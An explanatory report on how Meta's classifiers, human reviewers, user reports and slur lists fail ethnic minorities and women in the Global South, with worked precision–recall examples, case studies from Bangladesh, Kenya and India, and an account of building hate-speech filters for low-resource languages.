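# Failures of automated and crowd-based hate speech moderation for minorities and women in the Global South

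## How hate speech moderation works and who the affected users are

Content moderation means checking online posts against a platform's rules and acting on those that break them. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood et al., 2026) describes it as screening by AI classifiers and human reviewers together. Users also take part, mostly by reporting posts. Most large platforms forbid hate speech, meaning an attack on people because of a protected characteristic such as ethnicity, religion, caste or gender, though their exact definitions differ.

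Moderation can fail by leaving up content that breaks the platform's own rules (under-moderation) or by removing or hiding content that the rules allow (over-moderation). Both errors affect ethnic minorities, women and other targeted groups in the Global South, which here means Asia, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America, excluding their richest countries (some writers prefer "Majority World"). The consequences can be very serious. *Inside content moderation*, by Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn, recounts how Facebook posts against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, contributed to violence and displacement in Myanmar in 2017.

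### From the rule to the appeal

In an invented example, a Chakma woman in Bangladesh posts a photo of herself on Facebook. The Chakma are one of the country's Indigenous peoples, and most of their neighbours are Bengali. A stranger comments on the photo with an ethnic slur for her people, writing in Bengali but using Latin letters and a couple of English words. The example uses Facebook because its owner, Meta, has published an outline of each step of moderation. Other platforms differ in the details.

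Moderation starts with a rule, in this case Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy, which forbids direct attacks on people over characteristics that include ethnicity, caste, religion, sex and gender identity. The policy defines slurs as words that "inherently create an atmosphere of exclusion and intimidation" and places them in the more severe of its two tiers. The comment therefore breaks the rule, provided that somebody at Meta knows the word is a slur. People may still repeat a slur to condemn it or report on it, or use one about themselves, as long as their intention is clear. If it is unclear, Meta may remove the post.

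The next step is language detection. Filters and reviewers both do better in some languages than in others, so the language the software assigns to the comment affects how well it is moderated. Chakma is a low-resource language, one with little digital text or labelled data for training language software. Bengali has far more, but most of it is in Bengali script. The stranger's comment is an example of code-mixing, the use of two or more languages in one post, often in a borrowed script. As Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) point out in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, the resources for each individual language don't cover such writing well. A detector might well label the comment as English, or fail to identify a language at all.

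According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, from March 2026, its newer AI systems cover the languages spoken by 98% of people online, while the older ones covered about 80 languages. This is a large expansion, but the new systems could still leave out most of the world's more than 7,000 languages. Meta also gives no accuracy figures by language there, so readers can't tell how well the systems work in each language they cover.

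A filter, which engineers usually call a classifier, then estimates how likely the comment is to break a rule. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) separates this estimate from the action that follows. One model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and another system determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to human reviewers. The action depends on a threshold, the score above which a flag leads to removal or review. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the platform automatically removes comments scoring above 0.95 and sends others above 0.70 to a reviewer. If this comment scores 0.55 because the filter has had few examples of the slur in Latin letters, it stays under the photo without review.

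The woman can then file a user report, a complaint against a post or account that many platforms call a flag. Reports have become more important at Meta since January 2025. According to the digital rights group SMEX, the company announced then that it would still look for illegal posts and the gravest violations itself, but would act on milder ones only after a user complained. This shifts work onto the people under attack. A report does not guarantee that a person will look at the comment. Meta says that where its technology can analyse the content, the company may handle the report automatically, either acting on the content or doing nothing.

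If the report reaches the queue for human review, Meta ranks it by how much harm the content could do, how fast it is spreading, and how likely it is to break the rules. Using filter scores to decide which posts people see first is known as triage. A comment under one woman's photo is unlikely to be spreading fast, and the filter has already given it a middling score. A filter that handles her attacker's way of writing poorly can therefore both fail to trigger a removal and push her report down the queue.

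Eventually a reviewer opens the comment. Stenzel and colleagues write that platforms outsource much of this work to countries such as the Philippines and Kenya, while people in richer countries largely develop the guidelines. To decide correctly, the reviewer has to read Bengali in Latin letters and know what the word means to a Chakma. If Meta has no regular review team for a language, that language counts as unsupported, and the comment may go to someone who cannot read it. Meta's *Taking action* lists three possible responses: removing the content, reducing its distribution, or showing users a warning.

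Language models now often do the reviewing. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, June 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that such models had replaced half of all human review requests at Meta, and that the company wanted AI to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for certain content types by the end of the year. How well this works is in dispute. According to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Meta employees complained to the Guardian in November that the AI systems struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay. Meta answered that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be true, because an average over all languages depends mostly on the languages that supply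 most of the test cases, which are unlikely to include romanised Bengali.

The last step is the appeal. The stranger can appeal if Meta deletes the comment, and the woman can often ask for another review if Meta leaves it up. A small number of disputes go on to the Oversight Board, a Meta-funded body that reviews content decisions and advises Meta on its policies.

### Precision and recall in 100 comments

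Much of this depends on how good the filter is and where the threshold sits. Two measures describe the result. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really are hateful. Recall is the share of all hateful posts that the filter flags. Imagine 100 comments, 10 of them hateful and 90 harmless, and one filter with its threshold at three different heights:

| Threshold | Comments flagged | Hateful, flagged | Harmless, flagged | Hateful, missed | Precision | Recall |
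|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 4 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 75% | 30% |
| Middle | 12 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 50% | 60% |
| Low | 27 | 9 | 18 | 1 | 33% | 90% |

At the middle threshold, the filter flags 12 comments, 6 of which are hateful, so its precision is 6 out of 12. It finds 6 of the 10 hateful comments, so its recall is 6 out of 10. Lowering the threshold catches more hateful comments but also flags more harmless ones. If every flag led to deletion, the "harmless, flagged" column would count over-moderated comments, and the "hateful, missed" column would count under-moderated comments that users or reviewers still had to catch.

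Filters are less precise on real platforms than in this table, because hate is much rarer there than one comment in ten. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful, averaged across eight languages on one day in 2022. If the same filter screened 100,000 posts with that share of hate at the middle threshold, it would catch 174 of the 290 hateful posts and flag more than 6,600 harmless ones. Recall would still be 60%, but precision would drop from 50% to under 3%. This makes it less surprising that no threshold gave both high precision and high recall when Tonneau and colleagues tested real filters on representative tweets.

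Overall figures can also hide which groups are most affected by a filter's errors. A filter with 60% recall across a whole country might find 70% of the hate against the majority's most common targets and 10% of the hate against the Chakma. If the Chakma are a small part of the test data, the low recall for them barely changes the overall figure.

### Automated and crowd-based moderation

Automated moderation uses software to make or prepare decisions about content. Crowd-based moderation relies on ordinary users, who are normally unpaid. Most simply, they can report content. Some also volunteer as moderators of Facebook groups or Reddit communities, where they remove posts and ban members, often under their own local rules.

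In community notes, a newer form of crowd-based moderation, contributors write short notes that add context to a post, and other contributors rate them. The system publishes a note only if enough people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful, as the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* describes. Meta introduced community notes in the United States and began testing them in sixteen Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America in September 2026. In the United States, 1.4 million contributors had produced about 50,000 published notes in a year and a half, which Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, calculates as 0.036 notes per contributor. Meta's *Community Notes PAO* presents notes as an addition to content moderation, not a replacement for it. They are the wrong tool for the comment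 under the photo, because a note might correct a false rumour about the Chakma but would not take down a slur.

Most platforms combine filters, crowds and paid reviewers. A user report can send a post to a filter, a filter can send it to a reviewer, and Meta trains its technology on its reviewers' decisions. Mistakes can also pass from one part to the next. If reviewers keep rejecting reports about a slur they do not recognise, their decisions train the next filter to treat the slur as harmless.

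Moderation software does worst where training examples are scarce. Crowd moderation has a different weakness, because it depends on who takes part, and the crowd on a Bangladeshi page is mostly Bengali. Its members can organise against a minority through brigading or mass reporting. Brigading is a coordinated group attack on a user, discussion or post. In mass reporting, many accounts file complaints to get lawful content or an account removed.

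### Who the users are

The woman in the example uses a platform whose owner earns most of its money in richer markets and has less commercial reason to invest in hers. She is also marginalized within her own country, as a member of a small minority. *A Civics-oriented Approach to Understanding Intersectionally Marginalized Users' Experience with Hate Speech* (Sultana, Das and colleagues, 2024), which draws on interviews with Indigenous and Bengali users in Bangladesh, traces part of the difficulty to the "average user" that companies have in mind when they design for a country. About 98% of people in Bangladesh speak Bengali, and men hold most of the social power, so a company that adapts its moderation to the country will tend to adopt the viewpoint of urban Bengali men. Hiring more Bengali-speaking reviewers would help most of the country, but it might do little for a Chakma whose attackers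 are Bengali.

Similar layers exist elsewhere, along lines of religion, caste or language. Some of the affected groups are large. Women make up about half of every country's population, and a Bengali woman in Dhaka who speaks the majority language can still meet abuse that moderators dismiss as ordinary banter. Minority users' experience of hate speech also differs in kind, not only in amount. *Mod-Guide* (2026), a study of moderation for Indigenous and religious minorities in Bangladesh, describes it as markedly different from that of majority users.

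Harm that arises from several identities at once is called "intersectional". The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw used the idea to describe discrimination against Black women that neither race nor gender alone explains. In moderation, a comment telling women to get off the internet targets gender, and one calling the Chakma savages targets ethnicity. A comment saying that Chakma women are sexually available to any man who wants them targets both. Neither a Chakma man nor a Bengali woman would receive that comment, because it combines an ethnic stereotype with a sexual threat.

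Abuse that targets both ethnicity and gender is hard to handle at every step of moderation. Meta's policy puts calling a people savages in its more severe tier and insults about sexual promiscuity in its less severe one, so a reviewer who sees only the sexual insult may underrate the attack. Training a filter on one collection of misogynist posts and another of ethnic abuse may give it few examples that are both. A company that checks its error rates for women and for the Chakma separately can find both rates acceptable while the filter fails Chakma women.

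### How one group can suffer both errors

A community can get too much moderation and too little at the same time. Suppose the woman responds to her attacker with a post in Bengali script, in which she spells out the slur he used and asks her friends why anyone still talks like this. The filter detects the slur in its standard spelling and deletes her post, but leaves up his comment, which is in Latin letters. Meta's rules allow her to quote a slur in order to condemn it, so Meta has harmed her twice, by removing her post and by leaving his comment up.

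Sabadin and colleagues attribute this pattern solely to systems judging harm by a message's wording and not by what the message does. Such systems flag speech that resembles abuse, including condemnation and in-group use of slurs, and miss abuse in an unfamiliar form. *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?* (2026) reports both tendencies in Hindi-English posts, where systems that rely on word lists wrongly flagged posts condemning misogyny and other errors left explicit abuse unflagged. The benchmark's posts are synthetic, so it shows how the systems can fail but not how often they do so on a live platform. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) cites earlier research in which marginalised users said that platforms had removed their posts about hate speech but left the hate itself up.

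It is less certain how often the two errors affect the same people. Most evidence of over-moderation concerns varieties of English, particularly African American English, while most evidence of under-moderation concerns low-resource languages. Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that the overlap is largely an inference. When they tested five open systems in eleven languages, one system made both errors most often in the same language.

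If they are right about the cause, moving the threshold cannot fix the problem. A lower threshold would catch more attackers but also delete more replies like the woman's, and a higher one would do the reverse. Sending every uncertain post to a person avoids that trade-off, but *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) identifies a drawback for code-mixed posts. If some communities mix languages more than others, the extra scrutiny and delay fall mostly on them.

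## Writing rules that cover local forms of hate

Before a filter or reviewer can judge a post, the company has to decide what its rules forbid and whether they should be the same everywhere. Global rules have to allow for local knowledge, such as what the slur under the Chakma woman's photo means.

### One rulebook or many

One argument for a worldwide rulebook is that it treats everyone equally. Harrison Dupré reports that Meta, answering its employees' complaints in November 2026, said everyone on its platforms "is subject to the same set of rules". Under a shared rulebook, a Hindu in Bangladesh and a Muslim in India can claim the same protection, even if many of their neighbours would deny it to them.

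A single rulebook also gives governments less to bargain over. If Meta wrote separate rules for each country, officials could ask for a ban on insulting the nation or the majority religion, and a company with staff and revenue there would find it hard to refuse. In *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes*, Meta's chief executive, Zuckerberg (2025), complained that governments and legacy media "have pushed to censor more and more". Critics of Meta share some of this worry. Shahid and Vashistha (2023) point out in *Decolonizing Content Moderation* that platforms trying to adapt to the Global South often recruit moderators from government agencies and existing elites, which helps those in power silence dissidents.

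The argument for local rules is that words get their force from local history. The Oversight Board's *South Africa Slurs* (2022) upheld Facebook's removal of a post containing "k***ir", which the Board called degrading and harmful in a country still dealing with the legacy of apartheid. The word comes from an Arabic term for an unbeliever that is still ordinary in Islamic religious writing. A single worldwide rule for every form of the word would either delete theological discussion in Cairo or leave a racial slur up in Johannesburg.

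In practice, Meta mixes the two approaches. Its principles are global, but it keeps separate slur lists for different places, and its policy lets it treat certain words as stand-ins for a protected group "based on local nuance". The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much local knowledge goes into the details and whose knowledge is used.

### The study of restricted users in Bangladesh

Shahid and Vashistha make the fullest case against uniform standards. They interviewed 19 Bangladeshi users whom Facebook had restricted for breaking its rules, recruiting them through Bangladeshi Facebook groups and personal contacts. The interviews were in Bengali and lasted about 50 minutes each, and the researchers also collected 38 screenshots of violations. Eighteen participants were men, and all 19 had university degrees. Thirteen came from Dhaka, and the other six lived in North America or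 Europe.

Facebook had removed a wide range of material. It took down one man's photos of village children swimming naked as child nudity. Another man had moderated a health support group with 90,000 members, which Facebook deleted because people asking for blood donors had posted their phone numbers. Facebook also removed a page's historical images of atrocities from Bangladesh's war of independence. A student who joked about burning effigies of the semester after his exams got a notice for inciting violence. One participant, whom a stranger had called "Malaun", a slur for Bengali Hindus, asked what kind of behaviour it was to curse someone with that word. Facebook removed his question as hate speech and restricted him for a day.

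Shahid and Vashistha argue from such cases that uniform standards carry Western norms and repeat colonial patterns of power. A company abroad decides what people may say, profits from their data, and gives them little chance to object. Several participants also complained that the standards were in English, which many Bangladeshis cannot read.

The cases seem to support this only in part. The swimming children and the blood donors' phone numbers are real conflicts between local customs and a foreign rule, but those rules concern nudity and privacy. In most of the cases that involve abuse or threats, the problem seems to be how Facebook applied its rules. Meta's current policy lets people repeat a slur to condemn it, so a reviewer who understood the reply about "Malaun" should have left it up. Effigies of a semester don't break a rule against incitement on any sensible reading. Another participant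 had the opposite complaint. He reported Islamist militants who threatened to slaughter Hindus and activists, and Facebook answered that the posts broke no rule. He needed better enforcement of a rule that Western users would also recognise.

The study included only users whom Facebook had restricted, so it can't show how often Facebook gets such decisions wrong in Bangladesh. It has no Western comparison group, and Shahid and Vashistha cite earlier research in which Western users also complained that decisions were opaque and lacked common sense. Participants mostly had to guess why Facebook had removed their posts. Only one participant was a woman, so the study provides little evidence about how the rules work for women.

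A deeper difficulty with "local norms" is that a country has more than one set of them. Some participants felt that Facebook favours Western liberal values on feminism, atheism and gender conformity. But one of them ran a page with posts that supported feminism and condemned violence between religious communities. Conservative users reported these posts, and Facebook then penalised the page's administrators. Rules that followed majority opinion in Bangladesh would probably have been worse for that page. Adapting rules locally helps minorities if it draws on what the targeted group knows about the attacks on it, but can easily hurt them if it brings in the majority's view of what is acceptable.

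### Hate that a general rule misses

A rule against caste hate can still miss insults that don't name a caste. Meta's policy covers caste, and its examples of forbidden stereotypes include references to Dalits, the castes once treated as "untouchable", as menial labourers. But if a classmate tells a Dalit student to go back to sweeping the streets, people in her town would recognise the caste insult, while a reviewer elsewhere may see only rudeness about a job. The policy gives occupation some protection, but only when the post also refers to a protected characteristic.

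The opposite error occurs when a caste name is both an insult and an identity. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes a Facebook video from India about Udaiya Chamar, a 19th-century revolutionary. "Chamar" is a historical slur against Dalits that some now use with pride, and it was also the man's name. Meta removed the video and restored it only after the Oversight Board raised the case. The same group of cases included a comment from Ecuador with the word "cholo", which has likewise been used as a slur against people of Indigenous and mixed descent and as a term of pride among them.

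Attackers can also avoid words altogether. Meta's *Emojis Targeting Black People Bundle* (2025) covers a video about boys rising in Brazilian football that used a film scene of two characters arguing over who owns a monkey. The caption was a single monkey emoji. Meta's policy forbids comparing Black people to apes, including in visual form, so the rule covered the video, but Meta initially left it up. Meta later told the Board that its newer AI systems adapt better to regional code words, emojis and slang. If so, that would help with codes common enough for the systems to learn.

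Rumours about a group's customs are harder to moderate, because Meta defines hateful conduct as an attack on people "rather than concepts or institutions". If a post claimed that the Chakma steal their neighbours' dogs and cook them at festivals, a reviewer could treat it as an insult to the people or as a claim about one of their practices. Meta removes an attack on a practice only if extra context shows that it is likely to contribute to imminent physical harm, intimidation or discrimination. Relevant signs include an election, an ongoing conflict or recent violence against the group. These signs are easy to miss when the tension is confined to one district, and a rumour can cause much of its harm before any violence looks imminent.

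Where Meta draws the line between attacking a belief and attacking its believers is also a political choice. In *How Hate Frames Target Marginalized Communities and Police Dissent*, Khan (2026) argues that a post calling for Islam to be eradicated could stay up as an attack on a religion, while the same sentence about Zionism would come down because Meta treats "Zionist" as a stand-in for "Jewish". Khan bases this on her reading of the policy and does not test how Meta handles the two sentences. Her example does illustrate that protection depends on which stand-ins a company recognises, and small communities with no contacts at Meta may have nobody to propose any.

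Some images endanger women even though they contain no attack on anyone. Ahmad's (2026) article for Pakistan's Digital Rights Foundation, *One Size Fits All*, opens with two sisters, aged 15 and 16, from the northern region of Gilgit. Footage of them enjoying the rain spread beyond their home, drew harsh judgement on social media and, according to Ahmad, led to their deaths.

Reports from the time confirm the killings but give a different account of how the footage spread. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported in June 2013 that five masked men shot the girls and their mother at home in the town of Chilas, and that police suspected the girls' stepbrother of acting to restore the family's honour. A relative had probably sent the video to friends, and it then circulated on mobile phones. Global Voices (2013) also describes a mobile video that circulated locally. Ahmad gives no date and does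 not mention the mother. The case shows that an image with no nudity, insult or threat can get a girl killed, but it does not show that a platform's moderators failed, since the evidence points to people passing the video from phone to phone.

Ahmad quotes Amna Baig, who led a gender protection unit in Islamabad, on platform moderators' failure to flag leaked photos of women in "half-sleeves" or in public places as harmful. A hate speech rule cannot cover such a photo, because the photo contains no attack. Meta forbids revealing that someone belongs to certain at-risk groups, and Meta's *LGBTQ+ safety policies* apply this to sexual orientation and gender identity, but a photo of a woman in short sleeves does not reveal any hidden group membership. Banning all such photos would make the honour code part of Meta's rules and delete pictures that women post of themselves. A better rule would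 have Meta remove a photo if the woman in it said that someone had shared it without her permission and that it put her at risk. She would still need a way to tell Meta this, and Meta's report menu may have no category that fits.

### How Meta compiles slur lists

Meta's rules vary most openly by place in their treatment of slurs. Meta's *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* (2022) describes how regional teams study the use of a word, drawing on news articles and academic work, and collect at least 50 pieces of content that contain it. Policy teams then decide whether the word meets Meta's definition of a slur. Meta also asks civil society groups for suggestions and says it audits the lists every year. When a reviewer lacks context and sees no sign of a permitted use, Meta leans towards treating the post as a violation.

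Each list belongs to a "market", which Meta defines, as quoted by the Oversight Board, as a combination of countries and languages or dialects. Spanish in Chile and Spanish in Mexico can therefore have different lists. The Board found it unclear whether Meta enforces a market's list only in that market or worldwide. Meta adds to the confusion by saying that its review software highlights a slur from one market's list when it appears in another market's queue. The lists are confidential, so communities can't check whether Meta knows the words people use against them.

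Collecting 50 examples of a slur against a small minority may be hard. If people write an anti-Chakma slur in several spellings and two scripts, a search for any one version may find only a few posts. The regional team also needs to know that the word exists. In its decision on Arabic words, the Oversight Board warned that Meta could not compile nuanced slur lists without regular input from the targeted minorities in each country.

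The meanings of words also change. The Kenyan term "tugeges" comes from a Kikuyu word for someone who stares in puzzlement. During the 2022 elections, it was widely used for Kikuyu people who supposedly voted without thinking. Meta added it to its list for Swahili markets in January 2024, translating it as "retarded Kikuyu". By then, many Kenyans were using it for blindly loyal voters of any ethnicity. In February 2025, Meta's software deleted a comment that used the word to mock a politician's supporters, and a human moderator rejected the user's appeal. Meta removed the word from the list only after the Oversight Board asked about it, and restored the comment five months after it was posted.

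The Oversight Board's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025) concluded that the word should not have counted as a slur when the user posted it, and perhaps not even when Meta listed it. Kenyans disagreed about the word. The country's social cohesion commission had warned in 2024 that it "demeans and dehumanizes people", but had not called for a ban. Meta also told the Board that how often it runs audits depends on resources, including regional expertise, which is a weaker commitment than a yearly check. Similar problems arise with ordinary words that Meta links to violence, such as the Arabic "shaheed", often translated as "martyr".

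### Meta's 2025 changes

On January 7, 2025, Meta rewrote its hate speech rules and renamed them "hateful conduct". Schneider (2025), in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*, noted that the new version dropped the statement that hate speech "creates an environment of intimidation and exclusion". The change log that Meta publishes shows several edits that matter for women and minorities:

| Type of post | Before January 2025 | Since then |
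|---|---|---|
| Women described as household objects or property | Forbidden | Prohibition deleted |
| Arguments for keeping women out of teaching, police or military jobs | No stated exception | Expressly allowed |
| Claims that people are mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation | Forbidden | Expressly allowed |
| "I hate" or "I don't respect" a protected group | Forbidden | Prohibition deleted |
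| A people described as "primitives" | Named as an example of dehumanising speech | Example deleted, "savages" kept |
| Slurs, and references to Dalits as menial labourers | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The loss of "primitives" from the list of examples matters particularly for Indigenous peoples. The list is open-ended, so a reviewer could still remove a post that uses the word, but would have less guidance for doing so.

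Meta also treats hateful conduct as a less severe violation, so it now mostly waits for users to report it. The Oversight Board learned in the Kenyan case that Meta still detects and removes hateful conduct on its own in countries in crisis. Meta also did so in Kenya, which had no formal crisis designation, because campaigning for the 2027 elections had begun. Meta's enforcement has thus become more local, although its written rules still apply globally. The exception for crises is sensible, but it may not cover a minority facing violence in one district if Meta doesn't consider the country to be in crisis.

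Zuckerberg presented the changes as a return to the company's roots in free expression and a response to pressure for censorship. Two months after the US presidential vote, he also cited recent elections as a catalyst, Fortune (2025) reported. The "tugeges" case supports his complaint that automated enforcement removes legitimate political speech. But according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025), the new hate speech rules applied worldwide immediately, while other major changes started in the United States. People in Dhaka and Nairobi got new rules largely because of an American political argument. This supports Shahid and Vashistha's claim about Western power better than most of the removals in their interviews do.

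In April 2025 the Oversight Board made 17 recommendations on Meta's policy overhaul. It urged Meta to assess whether the changes could have "uneven consequences globally", according to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025). As of late November 2026, Meta's change log showed no later rewrite of the hateful conduct rules. The company was still defending the changes in July 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. Meta makes temporary exceptions to its reliance on user reports, and said in April 2026 that it might search proactively for hateful conduct around events such as the World Cup.

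### Did hateful comments increase?

The best-known attempt to measure the effect is *Safety Off*, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, published in June 2026. Its researchers collected nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the US House of Representatives, half of them Republicans and half Democrats, from the six months before the changes and the six months after. Language models labelled the comments, with an accuracy of about 79% in manual checks. The counts below come from Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* (2026), and the shares follow from them:

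| | Before | After | Share of comments before | Share of comments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All comments | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | | |
| Hateful comments | 6,900 | over 30,000 | 0.31% | 0.54% |
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 0.08% | 0.14% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 0.71% | 0.71% |

Hateful comments more than quadrupled, but comments of all kinds grew two and a half times, partly because Meta had also begun recommending more political content. The share of comments that were hateful rose by about 70%, while the share that were bullying did not rise. The number of attacks matters most to a politician reading her page, but the change in shares is a better measure of the effect of weaker moderation, though it could also reflect a different audience or an angrier political year. Meta disputed the conclusions and said its own data showed that the prevalence of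 hate speech was stable throughout 2025.

Some coverage left out whom the study sampled. The summary of *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) says that hateful comments on Facebook have quadrupled, though the article itself makes clear that the comments were aimed at US politicians. The study includes no users or politicians from the Global South, so it can't show whether hate against minorities or women there increased. It is also unclear whether any increase there would be larger or smaller than in the US. Where Meta's filters had worked poorly in the local language, switching off proactive detection removed less protection than it did in English, and Meta says it kept detection on in crisis countries. But where the filters had worked, the people under attack now depend on user reports, and a small minority has fewer people to file them.

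## Building and testing a filter for under-served languages

When Meta stopped searching for most hateful posts, users lost more protection the better its filters had worked in their language. To build a filter, engineers collect posts, have people label them, split the text into units that a program can process, train a model on the labelled text and test it on posts they kept out of the training. Mistakes at one stage carry forward to the next. If nobody collects posts with the anti-Chakma slur, the filter can't learn it, and a test drawn from the same collection won't show the gap.

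Platforms publish little about how they build and test filters for under-served languages, so the most detailed account comes from interviews. For *Think Outside the Data* (2025), Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha interviewed 22 people who build these filters or the language tools behind them. Most specialised in one of four languages: Tamil (about 80 million speakers in South Asia), Swahili (100 million in East Africa), Maghrebi Arabic (88 million in North Africa) and Quechua (8 million in the Andes). All four count as low-resource, although three of them have more speakers than Polish. Twelve interviewees worked at universities and four in safety teams at Meta, OpenAI or TikTok, while others ran startups or worked for firms that sell moderation tools. Fifteen were native speakers of one of the languages.

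### Collecting posts

The university researchers struggled to get posts. A professor in Tanzania wanted to track how hate speech changes between Kenyan elections. In 2007–08 people stirred up hatred with the word "madoadoa", Swahili for "spots". By 2022 they had switched to a phrase from a popular song, "sipangwi", meaning "I am not told what to do". The professor could not get the posts from either period. Twitter's free access in 2018–19 reached back only two weeks, and Meta, X and Reddit have since closed or restricted the tools that researchers used. TikTok gives research access only to people in the United States and Europe. A TikTok employee told Shahid and colleagues that companies had become guarded after ChatGPT came out because they wanted the text for their own language models.

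Open access to Twitter data had helped researchers. For *AfriHate*, Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) collected tweets in 15 African languages through Twitter's academic programme, which allowed up to 10 million tweets a month until the company suspended it. Twitter could identify only two of the languages, Amharic and Tigrinya, so the team mostly searched by keyword. Some of the keywords came from social media influencers, who asked their followers to submit insults anonymously. Even then, most of the Hausa tweets were harmless. The word "aboki", for example, means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south.

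Searching by keyword also affects which targets of abuse appear in the collection. *AfriHate* lists about 7,000 attacks on ethnicity and fewer than 400 on gender, with only two gender attacks in Hausa and none in Tigrinya or Zulu. Women who speak these languages surely get more abuse than that. Some of it may be in the larger "abusive" category, for which labellers did not record a target, and some probably contained none of the keywords. Either way, a filter trained on these tweets has few examples labelled as attacks on women for being women.

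### Labelling them

People then label the posts, and the filter learns to flag what they consider an attack. A researcher working on Tamil recruited feminist activists, gender scholars and survivors of harassment as labellers. They knew that "shuttlecock" is an insult for Muslim women who wear a burqa, and they recognised "you are my sweetheart", sent by a stranger, as part of the harassment Indian women face online. The researcher said companies usually recruit male gig workers, who would rate the sweetheart comment as harmless.

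Majority votes make this worse for small groups. Suppose two Bengalis and a Chakma label the comment under the photo, and only the Chakma labeller knows the slur. The two Bengalis outvote the Chakma labeller, and the comment enters the training data as harmless speech.

Native speakers often disagree about what counts as hate speech, even after training. Muhammad and colleagues had three or four people label each tweet as "hate", "abusive" or "neutral". Agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.46 in Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 in Kinyarwanda and Zulu. With three options, this means two labellers chose the same one about 64% of the time at the low end and 87% at the high end. The team published the individual labels as well as the final ones, so other researchers can find tweets that only a minority of labellers marked as hate.

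Companies have more money for labelling but don't always spend it well. One employee told Shahid and colleagues that Kenyan moderators had to label Swahili dialects they did not understand, partly because of poor language detection. Shahid and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that, during the war in Tigray, moderators from dominant ethnic groups influenced how ethnic hate was labelled, while minority moderators had little say.

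University teams depend on students and volunteers. A Quechua researcher said that labelling anything took months, since nobody could rush people who were helping out of generosity. To save time, some teams use an existing tool to pick out posts that look negative and label only those. The new collection then leaves out the posts the tool misses. A Swahili researcher found that the scores from Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, reflected American standards. The tool missed "dawg", which is friendly in the United States but disrespectful in Kenya.

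### Splitting words into units

Language models work with pieces of text called tokens, which can be whole words or parts of words. A common method for choosing them starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the most frequent adjacent pair in the training text, until the list of tokens reaches a set size. Because most of that text is English, common English words become single tokens, while words in languages less common in it are split into fragments.

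How a program splits words matters most in languages that build long words from many parts. The Quechua word "rimanqakuma" ("they will definitely speak") consists of "rima" (speak), "nqa" (future) and "kuma" (emphasis). A program that splits words based only on frequency might cut it into "riman", "qak" and "uma" (an invented example), none of which carries the meaning of a real part. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, which it learns from the contexts where the token appears. If the cuts fall in the wrong places, it learns little about "speak" that it can reuse in the thousands of other words with the same root. An insult in such a language can also take thousands of forms, most of them absent from the training data. A Quechua linguist told Shahid and colleagues that a splitter based on grammar improved results significantly.

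Many filters also clean up text before classifying it, which can erase an insult. Stemming reduces words to their roots, as in "beautiful" to "beauty". One Tamil researcher described a stemmer that turned "mulaicchu", a word for nipples common in sexual harassment, into "mulai", which means "sprout", and the model then ignored it. Normalisation corrects playful spellings, but "aammaa" could be a drawn-out "ama" (yes) or a distorted "amma" (mother), which appears in gendered slurs. Large language models generally skip both steps, so these errors mostly affect older and cheaper filters.

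Code-mixing causes problems at several steps. The hashtag #TupataneTuesday joins a Swahili word for "let's meet each other" to an English day of the week, and the program has to detect the change of language to split the hashtag correctly. Grammar tools trained on pure Tamil fail on the mixture of Tamil and English that people post. One Tamil researcher complained that many colleagues treat mixed text as low-quality data, although this is how people in non-English-speaking countries write online.

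### Training, with or without English

When a company has few labelled posts in a language such as Swahili, its cheapest option is to translate English training data into Swahili, or to translate Swahili posts into English and run its English filter on them. Both methods lose the words that matter most for detecting hate speech. For example, "madoadoa" correctly translates as "spots", which an English filter would not normally flag.

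Translations are also often poor. Kenyan researchers found that Google Translate favoured an outdated form of Sheng, a mixture of Swahili and English that young people keep changing. Quechua researchers objected to companies' reliance on old Bible translations and colonial-era texts, which are unlikely to contain current insults.

The alternative is to train on local posts. The best model that Muhammad and colleagues tested, AfroXLMR-76L, had already been trained on general text in all 15 languages. They trained it further (fine-tuned it) on the labelled tweets. They then compared it with GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, which was given only 20 labelled examples. The scores below are F1 scores for the "hate" category. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only if both are high. The filter in the earlier example, with 50% precision and 60% recall,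 would score 55 out of 100.

| Language | Fine-tuned AfroXLMR-76L | GPT-4o with 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 91 | 75 |
| Swahili | 88 | 80 |
| Zulu | 80 | 68 |
| Hausa | 73 | 41 |
| Xhosa | 72 | 38 |
| Algerian Arabic | 56 | 71 |
| Somali | 33 | 45 |
| Yoruba | 12 | 53 |

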